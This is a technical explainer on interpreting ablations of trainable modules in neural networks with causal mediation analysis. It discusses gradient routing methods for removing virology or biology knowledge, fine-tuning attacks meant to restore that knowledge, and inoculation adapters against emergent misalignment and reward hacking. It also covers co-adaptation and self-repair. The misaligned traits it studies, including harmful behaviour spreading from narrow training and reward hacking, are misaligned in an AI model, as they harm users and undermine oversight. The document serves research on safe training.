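Gradient routing intervenes on the routes themselves. When target examples update the module but not the kept weights, the developer has in effect set x = 1 for the module and x = 0 for the kept weights. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) points out that effects defined by separate interventions of this sort differ from mediator-based effects, even when the same formula computes both. This distinction applies to neural networks because a module that has learned from the target data changes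 how the kept weights learn from everything else. Routing alone therefore does not guarantee that the kept weights end at K(0), even if no target example ever updates them.

### An absent module is not an untaught one

To measure the path through the module, a tester would replace M(1) with M(0), the module as it would be if it had trained without the target data. An ablation replaces it with nothing, written ∅. Subtracting and adding S(M(0), K(1)) shows what the difference amounts to:

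ablation gap = S(M(1), K(1)) − S(∅, K(1))
= [S(M(1), K(1)) − S(M(0), K(1))] + [S(M(0), K(1)) − S(∅, K(1))]
= path effect through the module + loss of the module's general capacity

Even without being trained on virology papers, a module would have learned some grammar and scientific vocabulary if it was active while the network trained on other text. Deleting the module also removes this general knowledge, which lowers virology scores for a reason unrelated to virology.

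The additive network from the earlier example can show this if it has a second input, z, alongside the input x. The correct answer is x + z, where z is zero in general examples and varies only in target examples. The output is (k₁ + m₁)x + (k₂ + m₂)z, where k₁ and k₂ are kept weights and m₁ and m₂ are module weights. All four weights start at zero and learn at equal rates, x and z are uncorrelated, and the general examples come before the target examples. The score on a target test is the slope on x plus the slope on z, so a perfect network scores 2. A filtered reference model learns the full slope on x and none of the slope on z, so it scores 1.

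The table compares three ways to train. With no routing, the kept weights and the module share both slopes equally. With routing, target examples update only the module, so the module holds the whole slope on z. In the last column, the developer also switches the module off during general examples, so the kept weights learn the whole slope on x.

| | No routing | Routing | Routing, module off for general examples |
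|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Module replaced by M(0) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablated network | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Filtered reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path effect through the module | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| General capacity lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ablation gap | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With no routing, the ablated network's kept weights still hold half of the slope on z. The network has also lost half of its general skill, and the two effects happen to cancel, so it matches the filtered reference model exactly. With routing alone, the ablated network keeps no target knowledge but scores only half as much as the filtered model.

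Switching the module off for general examples makes M(0) zero, so the ablation gap equals the path effect. But the full, ablated and filtered scores are the same as with no routing, so a reader couldn't tell from them which training rule the developer had used. A test on general examples would distinguish the two rules, because the ablated network has a slope of 0.5 on those examples with no routing, and a slope of 1 if the module was off for them in training.

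### Selective gradient masking

Two recent studies use filtered reference models as their main comparison. The researchers behind *Beyond Data Filtering* developed a form of gradient routing called Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM. The module is a thin slice of every layer, consisting of one attention head in 32 and a few dozen neurons. Training treats three groups of examples differently:

| Examples | Module during prediction | Weights that change |
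|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target data | On | Module only |
| Labelled as general data | Set to zero | Kept weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

The rule for labelled general data trains the kept weights to work without the module, but it covers only a quarter of the general text in one experiment and a tenth in the other. The module is on for the rest and can learn general skills from it, so M(0) is not empty here.

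In the bilingual experiment, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Because they knew the language of every story, they could train a model on perfectly filtered data. They could also hide a chosen share of the Spanish among the unlabelled examples and filter the data using the same faulty labels, so that the filtered model trained on the hidden Spanish.

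They measured *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next, so a high loss on Spanish text means that the model predicts Spanish badly. With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the ablated model ended with almost the same Spanish loss as the perfectly filtered one. Its English loss was slightly higher than that of the model whose filter missed 1%, and about equal to that model's English loss after 80% of its training. Whenever some Spanish was hidden, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, and the difference was largest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

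The researchers also expressed the Spanish ability left after ablation as an equivalent amount of training data. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the ablated model. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after ablation its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio, which they call *leakage*, is about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same tokens would have 100% leakage by definition. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

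This is more informative than a comparison with one filtered model, because it places the ablated network on a scale that starts at no target data. Any general damage from the ablation still counts as missing Spanish, so the comparison can understate what the kept weights learned. The embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network, also stayed in the model in this experiment and learned from both languages.

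The second experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them from articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labels as biology. No filter is perfect here because articles on other subjects contain biology too, so the researchers trained two filtered models. The weak filter dropped the biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

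The next table converts each loss into the share of an unfiltered model's training compute that would have been enough to reach it.

| | Biology | Related sciences | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, ablated | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models trained for the same number of steps, with other articles in place of the removed ones. This gave them a slight advantage on general text, which is why they exceed 100% on general topics.

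The ablated model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, yet it kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strictly filtered model. General damage alone would not produce that pattern, and SGTM also had a higher biology loss than the filtered models at any given loss on general topics. Some of the difference could still come from skills that the module learned from unlabelled text and that matter mainly in biology articles. In the bilingual experiment, which had a perfect reference, SGTM approached but did not surpass it. This suggests that much of SGTM's advantage on Wikipedia came from biology that the filters had missed.

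In the default version, the full network was already poor at biology before ablation. Its loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with only 15% of the compute, because the small module had to learn nearly all the labelled biology on its own. With a larger module and looser masking, the figure was 70% before ablation and 12% after it. The default version is the better match for a filtered model, but its ablation gap is the difference between a model that is weak at biology and one that is very weak at it. A developer who also wants a version with the knowledge intact, for trusted users, needs to check the full network's performance on biology as well.

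### Correcting the loss after ablation

All the losses above, apart from the leakage figures, come from models that the researchers adjusted after training. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities. An ablation can produce logits that no training run would produce. If the kept weights came to depend on the module to raise the probability of Spanish words, removing it may leave those words with probabilities far below chance.

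The effect on loss can be large. A model with no ability in Spanish that guesses evenly among the 50,257 tokens of this vocabulary has a loss of 10.8. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7. By the usual measure, the second model seems to have lost far more of its ability in Spanish, even though it has no less than the first.

The researchers dealt with this by *logit calibration*. They added a trainable constant to each token's logit, 50,257 in all, and trained these constants to reduce the loss on general and target text, weighting general text 100 times as heavily. They calibrated every model, including filtered models that had never seen the target data. A constant for each token can account for Spanish words being common, but it can't give a model information about which Spanish word follows which.

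Calibration recovers only the part of the general capacity lost when ∅ replaces M(0) in the formula that a fixed shift for each token can express. It is also a small amount of training after the removal, on text that includes target data, so the calibrated drop is no longer a pure deployment ablation. This is acceptable for a comparison with filtered models, since every model is calibrated in the same way.

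The leakage figures use uncalibrated losses, so leakage would look smaller than it was if the ablation pushed Spanish words to artificially low probabilities. On Wikipedia, the researchers also checked the loss token by token and found that it was higher across biology text generally, and that a few extreme tokens did not account for the average.

Each model was then fine-tuned on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss fell to that of the unfiltered model. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology text, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method meant to suppress knowledge in an already trained model, needed only 13 million.

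A generally worse model might relearn slowly for that reason alone. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the models were about as good as SGTM on general topics. SGTM took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, and the researchers infer that the ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

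### One network in place of five

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* presents gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer has a main block of neurons, the core, and several much smaller blocks, the modules, one for each kind of target data. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the core and any modules that are on. The label on each batch of training data determines which module takes part, and the network has no router to choose among them.

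Target batches use the core and the matching module. Each one updates the module, and with a fixed probability, called the auxiliary spread, it also updates the core and all other shared weights. General batches train the core, and some also switch on a randomly chosen module so that the core works with or without one. In the main experiment on dangerous subjects, the auxiliary spread was set to 0.5, so about half of the target batches updated the weights kept after ablation.

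The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics each had a module, and the other 44 were general data. The researchers compared five configurations of a single network (the core alone and the core with each module in turn) to five models trained separately on filtered data. They report a *compute ratio*, which is the fraction of its training that a model trained on all the data needed to reach the same loss.

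| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the target text. The filtered models score 0.78 on topics left out of their training data because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens also helps to predict other stories. The right target score after removing a topic is therefore well above zero, and it can be measured only with a filtered model.

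A second test used 800-million-parameter models, 16 billion tokens of general data, and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a private codebase. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the target papers, so that a model could not score well on virology just by learning the format. On general, kept and removed subjects, GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering.

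Another method trains a filtered model, freezes it and then adds an adapter for each subject. Its ablated model also matched the filtered model, as expected, because detaching the adapters gives back the filtered model.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 512 sequences from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM and the filtered models recovered little of the removed knowledge, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attack used only 1.3% as much text as the original training had on each subject, and the researchers expect a larger attack to restore some of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

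*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* compares the GRAM configuration that keeps virology with a filtered model of the same size, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and on the removed subjects both fell further behind the model trained on all the data as size increased. The models at the two largest sizes were each trained only once. The ratios are relative, and larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, according to the researchers' summary of the paper.

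### What a match with filtering shows

In the additive network, leftover target knowledge and lost general capacity could cancel to give a perfect match. The experiments with children's stories suggest that something similar can happen in practice. The researchers varied the auxiliary spread and measured the results:

| | General stories | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
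| Auxiliary spread 0.3 (used in the comparison) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Auxiliary spread 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 |

At a spread of 0, no target batch updates the kept weights, and the ablated network does worse than a filtered model on the removed topics. Missing knowledge of those topics can't explain the shortfall, because the filtered model was never trained on them. The ablated network is also worse on general stories, so at least part of the shortfall is lost general capacity. At a spread of 1, every target batch updates the kept weights, and the ablated network does clearly better than a filtered model. The setting of 0.3 is near the point where the two errors balance. A match on the removed topics therefore depends partly on tuning and needs to be accompanied by a match on general text. GRAM comes within 0.02 of the filtered model on general text, which leaves some room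 for cancellation, but not much.

A developer who mainly cares how the deployed model behaves may be content if the ablated model performs like a filtered one on target text, on general text and under fine-tuning. It is then about as safe as a filtered model against the threats those tests represent. It also has a filtered model's weaknesses. When a reader asked Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves, they replied that the same question applies to filtering. A user could also put a large amount of virology text in either model's prompt, and the developer would have to watch for that separately.

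When the filter misses examples, the ablated model is compared with one that has trained on some of the data it was meant to exclude. In one GRAM experiment, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained on it with the core and all modules active and learning. On the removed subjects, the compute ratio was 0.60 for GRAM after ablation and 0.85 for filtering. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 and 0.99.

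The filtered model that GRAM beat here had trained on half of the target data, so it does not represent the condition x = 0. The result shows that the unlabelled half taught GRAM's kept weights much less than it taught an ordinary network, though it may still have taught them something. A reference model trained on data filtered with perfect labels reached only 0.92 on general text. The researchers think the other models did better because the target data also help with general text. If so, some of what the target data taught remained in GRAM's kept weights after the ablation.

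A poor filter is therefore an easy standard to beat. An ablated model that only equals it may have retained as much as a model can learn from the examples the filter missed. One that does worse at removal has retained more, unless its general skills are better. To find out how far an ablated model is from x = 0, a researcher needs data with reliable labels, all of which the filter can use while the routed network gets only some, as in the bilingual experiment.

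*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an essay on an online forum, explains why routing might tolerate missing labels. According to the essay, once a module holds the dangerous facts, the network can use it to predict them in unlabelled text, so training does little to store them again elsewhere, provided the module is large enough to hold them. One commenter objected that gradients passing back through the module would also store the facts in earlier layers, which remain after the module is ablated. SGTM blocks those updates only for labelled examples.

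The GRAM and bilingual experiments also hid labels at random, so the unlabelled target examples resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual examples, which a module trained on typical examples may be least able to absorb.

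## How the kept weights adapt to the module

The pure indirect effect measures how much training beside a module changed what the kept weights can do without it, but very different changes can give the same number. One network may lack a behaviour after the module is removed because its kept weights never learned it. Another may lack it because its kept weights learned to produce it from a signal the module sent, in which case the behaviour could return if something else supplied that signal.

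*Co-adaptation* means that the kept weights and the module take values during joint training that they would not have taken if trained separately. For the kept weights, this means K(1) ≠ K(0). That condition almost always holds, because any module that affects the output also affects the gradient, and small early differences between two runs leave them with different weights. A more useful definition is that the kept weights have co-adapted with respect to a score if replacing K(0) with K(1) changes that score, either with the module absent or with it attached. The module may stay frozen throughout training, in which case only the kept weights adapt.

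### Four forms of co-adaptation

For a kept weight k, an output f and a loss L, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∂L/∂k = ∂L/∂f × ∂f/∂k

The first factor is the error signal, which depends on how far the output is from the target. The second is the sensitivity of the output to k. A module that only adds to the output changes the error signal, and one whose output passes through k also changes the sensitivity.

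In *sharing*, the module and the kept weights each learn part of the behaviour, and they stop learning when together they have removed the error. For example, in the additive network with equal learning rates, each weight ended with half the slope. The kept weights learn less than they would have alone, so the pure indirect effect is negative.

In *displacement*, the module supplies the behaviour before the kept weights have learned it. The error signal is close to zero from the start, so the kept weights get little gradient towards the behaviour and stay near their starting values. The pure indirect effect is again negative and can be as large as the whole behaviour.

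*Counter-adaptation* occurs when the module supplies too much of the behaviour or opposes it. The gradient then drives the kept weights to offset the module, and this offset remains after ablation. If the module supplied too much, the pure indirect effect is negative and larger than the whole behaviour. If the module opposed the behaviour, the kept weights overshoot and the effect is positive.

In *reliance*, the kept weights take the module's output as an input. A weight applied to that output gets a gradient proportional to it, so the weight can learn only while the module is on, and what it learns has no effect once the module is off. The pure indirect effect is negative if the kept weights would otherwise have learned the behaviour another way, and zero if they had no other way to learn it.

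There is no sharp line between these forms. When the module in the additive network learned ten times faster than the kept weight, the kept weight ended up with only 0.09 of the slope, which still counts as sharing but is close to displacement. A large network can also show several forms at once, for different behaviours or in different layers.

### A frozen module of strength c

A network with one trainable weight is enough to show displacement and counter-adaptation. Its output is (k + c)x and the correct answer is x, so the target slope is 1. The module contributes a fixed slope c, and the kept weight k starts at zero. Under gradient flow with learning rate a,

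dk/ds = a(1 − c − k), which gives k = (1 − c)(1 − e^(−as))

The kept weight therefore ends at 1 − c, the part of the slope left for it to learn. Detaching the module here means setting c to zero while holding the kept weight fixed, which leaves a slope of 1 − c.

| | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablated network | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
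| Never had the module | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Pure indirect effect | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At c = 1, displacement is complete. The error is zero at the first step, so k never changes, and detaching the module leaves a slope of 0. At c = 1.5, the kept weight has to learn −0.5 to bring the total back to 1. Detaching the module then leaves a slope of −0.5, so the ablated network does worse than it did before training.

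With little compute, a developer who saved the starting weights can score them without the module and compare the result with the ablated network's score. Similar scores are consistent with displacement, while a clearly lower score for the ablated network suggests that the kept weights learned an offset. The check works only if the score can fall below its starting value. If a model shows an unwanted trait in 0% of its answers before training, for example, a simple rate cannot show any counter-adaptation against that trait.

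The ablation gap in this network is c throughout training. The total effect is c·e^(−as), which starts at c and shrinks toward zero as the network without the module catches up. When a frozen module adds to the output, ablation measures the module that the developer put in and gives no information about what the training did.

### Reliance can look exactly like sharing

We can produce reliance by adding a second kept weight, u, that multiplies the module's output. The network's output becomes (k + uc)x, with c frozen at 1 and both kept weights starting at zero. When the network trains with the module attached, k and u receive the same gradient, so each ends at 0.5. Detaching the module after training removes u's contribution and leaves a slope of 0.5. When the network trains without the module, u gets no gradient, so k learns the whole slope.

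The full network scores 1, the ablated network 0.5, and the network that never had the module 1. The additive network with equal learning rates produced the same three scores through sharing. The two cases differ only in the transplanted network, which attaches the module to kept weights trained without it. Attaching the module raised the slope to 1.5 under sharing, but here the slope stays at 1 because u is still zero. The interaction is therefore 0 under sharing and 0.5 under reliance, where it accounts for the entire ablation gap.

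If the network has no k, the module is the only route to the behaviour, and u learns the whole slope. The ablation gap and the total effect are then both 1, and the pure indirect effect is zero. But all of the behaviour requires both the module and the adapted weight, just as recovery in the aspirin example required both drugs.

The difference matters for safety because, after ablation, the relying network still contains a trained weight, u = 0.5, which would work again if any other component began to send it a similar signal. The sharing network has no such dormant weight, and its score already reflects whatever it retains of the behaviour.

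### Displacement on purpose

Developers can use displacement to keep a trait out of a model. The problem arises when the training data teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, attach a module that already has the unwanted trait, so that training has little reason to put it anywhere else. The method has three stages:

1. Train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
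2. Freeze it, attach it, and train a second adapter on the task data, which show both traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

In one experiment, the task data were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without developing *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful material starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat examples whose answers a language model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. They then trained the second adapter on the French advice, removed the first, and asked the model about other subjects.

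They measure success by *suppression strength*. In the notation used here, with Y(start) for the model before task training, it is

suppression strength = [Y(0, 0) − Y(0, 1)] / [Y(0, 0) − Y(start)]

The numerator is the pure indirect effect with its sign reversed, and the denominator is the amount of the unwanted trait that training without the module would have added. A value of 1 means perfect suppression and 0 means none. For the frozen module above, suppression strength equals c. So the experiment measures the quantity that a deployment ablation leaves unknown, without needing a score with the first adapter still attached.

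The usual alternative is *inoculation prompting*, where developers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drop the instruction afterwards. Riché and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that this cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in a production training run. In one version of their own paper, which has twelve set-ups (a later revision has nine), the adapter suppressed the unwanted trait better than the prompt in ten set-ups and equally well in the other two. The results varied widely between set-ups. Overall, the adapter preserved the wanted traits no better than the prompt did, and in three set-ups it preserved them less well.

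A prompt can only bring out behavior that a model is already capable of and will produce when asked, whereas an adapter can add new behavior. In one test, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on French answers written in a cipher. The prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an adapter that already supplied the cipher, the model largely learned to answer in plain French, even though the task data contained no plain French.

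Two observations support displacement as the explanation. In most set-ups the training loss started lower with the adapter attached, as expected if the adapter had already removed part of the error. A frozen adapter of the same size with random weights had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the network is not enough.

However, adapters that carried an unrelated trait also weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait in several set-ups, though less than the matching adapter did. Displacement cannot explain this, because these adapters supplied neither trait. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the traits as conditional on the adapter's presence, which would be reliance. If so, some of the suppression in the main experiments may also be reliance, and the deployed weights may contain more of the unwanted trait than the scores indicate.

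The researchers looked for hidden triggers by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Prompts that resembled or negated the inoculation prompt often brought the trait back after inoculation prompting, but rarely or never after training with the adapter. An automated search for other triggers found none that the original model didn't already have, though the search was very small. These are weak tests of reliance on an adapter, because a text prompt may not reproduce a signal that the adapter added in many layers. Re-attaching the unrelated adapter would be a more direct test. That adapter does not carry the trait, so if the trait came back, it must be stored in the deployed weights.

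Image generators provide a second example. To make a generator draw a particular person, developers often train an adapter to reconstruct photographs of people, and the adapter learns to copy pose and expression along with the face. In *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a frozen helper module to supply pose and expression during training, then removed it. The resulting adapter's error in following a requested head pose was 12.7, compared with 16.1 for an adapter trained without the helper, while the two measures of facial likeness hardly changed. A different helper, which absorbed the general look of the training photographs, lowered the pose error to 13.3 but also reduced one of the likeness measures from 0.715 to 0.671, which shows that displacement can also remove some of the wanted trait.

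### Displacement wears off

In the frozen-module example, a module of strength 1 leaves no error. Language models train on log-probabilities, where some error always remains. The gradient towards a response is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that response.

Suppose a model shows a trait 1% of the time, a frozen module raises this to 90%, and every training example shows the trait. The module therefore cuts the initial error signal from 0.99 to 0.10. Suppose training changes only the trait's logit, and the module adds a constant to that logit. Let one unit of training be the time a model without the module takes to reach 90%. Solving the gradient-flow equation gives the following rates for the trait, measured with no module attached.

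| Units of training | Trained without the module | Trained with it, then ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 64% |

Displacement slows the kept weights' learning but does not stop it. Between the first row and the last, the pure indirect effect shrinks from −87 to −36 percentage points. In logits it grows slightly, from −5.8 to −6.8, because the kept weights still lag by about the amount the module supplied. A developer cares about the rate, and in percentage points most of the protection is gone.

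The figures are only illustrative, since real models have far more than one number to adjust. But a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a similar pattern for inoculation prompting, whose effect in some cases weakened with more passes through the training data. A suppression figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the model was trained.

### Cutting a network in two

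The best-known early evidence of reliance comes from image classifiers. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how well the lower layers of a network trained on one task would serve another. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top, and trained the new layers on B.

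Poor performance in this experiment could mean that the copied layers were too specialized in A, or that they worked only with the upper layers that had trained beside them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers copied the lower layers of the B network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B again. Specialization could not explain a loss in this control, because the task, data and architecture were unchanged.

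Cuts after the first or second layer did not lower accuracy. Cuts after layers three to six did, most of all after the fourth and fifth, and by the seventh the drop had nearly disappeared. When the copied layers were trained along with the new ones, accuracy returned to about its original level at every cut. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had developed "fragile co-adapted features", which the upper layers could not relearn alone. Each network took more than nine days to train on one graphics processor, so they ran few repetitions.

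The control showed that, for cuts after layers three to five, most of the loss in moving from A to B came from broken co-adaptation. Specialization dominated only for cuts after layers six and seven. Without the control, specialization would have seemed to explain the entire loss.

Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) note in *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* that the second round of training could in principle find the same solution as the first, since the original upper layers fit the frozen lower ones well. The loss therefore shows that gradient descent had trouble finding matching upper layers, not that the lower layers lacked information the task needed.

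Sato and colleagues propose to prevent this kind of reliance by pairing the lower layers, at each training step, with a new, weak classifier fitted to only a few examples, so that the layers cannot adapt to any one classifier. A related precaution in the GRAM networks is to switch on a random module for some of the general data.

Replacing the upper layers differs from detaching a module, because a classifier without upper layers produces no classification. The control still shows that two parts of a network can depend on each other's exact weights even when neither is specific to a different task or dataset.

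### Self-repair happens during the test

When a researcher disables one component of a network, other components sometimes compensate, which is called *self-repair*. The weights stay fixed, but the remaining components produce different outputs because their inputs have changed. Self-repair is easy to confuse with co-adaptation, which changes weights during training.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a language model with seven billion parameters and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer and made up for part of the lost contribution. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which might have been expected to produce such backups because it switches off random neurons during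 training so that the network learns to work without them.

Some late layers in the same model pushed down the answer that the attention layers pushed up. This resembles counter-adaptation, but the opposing push weakened when the researchers disabled an attention layer, whereas a counter-adapted weight such as the k = −0.5 above stays at full strength after the module is removed. The late layers were responding to their input at test time, and only a second training run could show whether their weights had formed to offset the attention layers.

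McGrath and colleagues call the overall change after disabling a layer its "total effect", because they treat the layer's activation as the exposure and never vary the training. For a removable module, the exposure also includes whether the module was present during training, so the change after removing it from the trained network, including any self-repair, is the total *direct* effect. Y(0, 1) is the ablated network's score after its remaining components have responded.

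In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper on a method for finding such backups, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The model's margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged 2.57. Earlier research had identified three primary attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads.

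| Heads removed | Fall in margin | Sum of the falls from removing each head alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing the primary heads lowers the margin by 0.28 while the backups are available, and by another 1.00 once the backups are gone. Together the two groups account for half of the margin, though neither looks important by itself.

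The researchers also removed the primary heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Self-repair therefore reduced the loss from about 0.85 to 0.28.

Ablating heads one at a time misses the backup heads almost completely. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their individual ablation effects, none of the eight backups came in the top 20. About six of the eight did when the ranking used how much each head's effect grew after the primary heads were removed. Researchers know the backup heads in advance only for this task in one small model, so the second ranking has been tested this way only once.

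Self-repair and displacement distort the usual interpretation of an ablation in opposite directions. With self-repair, a module can produce most of the behaviour in the intact network and still have a small ablation gap, because other components compensate when it is removed. With displacement, the gap is large even though the network would have learned the behaviour without the module. Both can occur in one network and partly cancel. The developer can detect self-repair by comparing activations before and after the removal, but needs K(0) to detect displacement.

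### In what sense co-adaptation "confounds" an ablation

A confounder is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. If well-organized students were more likely to join the training programme and to pass the exam, organization would confound the comparison between the two groups. A deployment ablation is an unconfounded intervention, because the tester decides whether the module is attached and the kept weights are identical in both conditions. Co-adaptation helped determine those weights, but it cannot influence the tester's choice.

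Some researchers use "confound" more loosely, to mean that a result has a rival explanation. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that a model may learn to show a trait only when its prompt resembles the one used in training. A low score on ordinary prompts would then partly reflect the change of prompt, and the model might still have the trait. In this section's terms, reliance competes with displacement as an explanation for the low score.

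Co-adaptation causes errors when people use the ablation gap to estimate an effect it doesn't measure. If they read it as the total effect, they are wrong by the size of the pure indirect effect. Testing on more prompts or averaging over more training runs does not remove that error.

It is also a mistake to infer from the gap which part of the model learned from the training data. An inoculation adapter is frozen while the model trains on the task data, so it cannot learn anything from those data. Detaching it from the finished model might still remove the unwanted trait, and someone could wrongly conclude that the task data had put the trait in the adapter. In the frozen-module example with c = 1, neither the module nor the kept weights learned anything from the task data, and the behaviour came entirely from the module's earlier training.

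Confounding in the strict sense appears when researchers compare ablation gaps across separately trained models. Suppose they find that models with larger gaps also perform better. The researchers did not assign the gaps, and both the gap and the performance depend on the learning rates, the size of the module, the data mixture and the length of training.

The additive network with equal learning rates shows how misleading this can be. Suppose three copies of it differ only in how long they train.

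| Training time | Full network's score | Ablation gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The gap is always half of the score, so the two are perfectly correlated. The total effect falls as the gap rises, because the full network has little left to learn over this period, while a network without the module is still catching up. A researcher who inferred from the correlation that the module matters most in the best models would therefore be wrong. Training length is a common cause of the gap and the score. Comparing models of equal training length would remove it, but differences in learning rate or module size could still produce a similar pattern.

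## What counts as removing the module

In the examples so far, an absent module was usually a weight set to zero. In a full-sized network, other components read the module's output, and a tester who switches the module off has to decide what they receive instead. Researchers use at least five replacements:

- *zero ablation*: zeros
- *mean ablation*: the module's average output over many inputs
- *resample ablation*: the module's output on another, randomly chosen input
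- *optimal ablation*: the constant that harms performance least
- *bypassing*: the module's own input, passed on unchanged

For some modules, the tester has further choices. If a memory table sits behind a gate, for example, the tester can empty the table or close the gate.

"Module absent" is a treatment with several versions, but causal inference normally assumes that a treatment has only one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists this assumption among those hidden in the notation Y(1) and Y(0), and notes that it can fail for treatments with complex components. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of breastfeeding. Some mothers stop within weeks of starting and others continue for months, with or without supplements. The effect of "starting breastfeeding" on a baby's weight at three months depends on which of these one means.

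A treatment can have several versions without causing a problem if they all lead to the same outcome. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) calls this condition treatment-variation irrelevance and treats different doses as versions of a treatment. When the outcomes differ, each version needs its own potential outcome, as in *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020). For a module, let Y(v, 1) be the score of the co-trained network when replacement v is used in place of the module's output. The ablation gap is then Y(1, 1) − Y(v, 1), which is a different direct effect for each v.

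A developer who wants to know how the deployed model will behave can test the version that will be deployed, which is usually the one with the module's parameters deleted. If the network adds the module's output to that of the rest of the layer, as in GRAM, then deleting, zeroing and bypassing the module are equivalent, because each removes the same term from the sum. Choosing how to remove the module is harder for someone who wants to infer the module's contribution from the drop in performance.

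### One multiplication, several answers

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a kept weight k and then by the module m, so its output is k·m·x. The target output is 4x. Both weights start at the same small positive value and learn at the same rate, so they stay equal and end at k = m = 2.

Setting m to zero reduces the slope from 4 to 0, so the ablation gap is 4. Bypassing the module means setting m to 1, which reduces the slope to 2 and gives a gap of 2. If the network trains with the module bypassed from the start, k grows to 4 and the slope is again 4. The total effect of the module, compared with a bypass, is therefore zero.

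Setting k to zero also leaves a slope of 0. Zero ablation therefore attributes 100% of the slope to the module and 100% to the kept weight, for a total of 200%, because the whole slope depends on both weights together.

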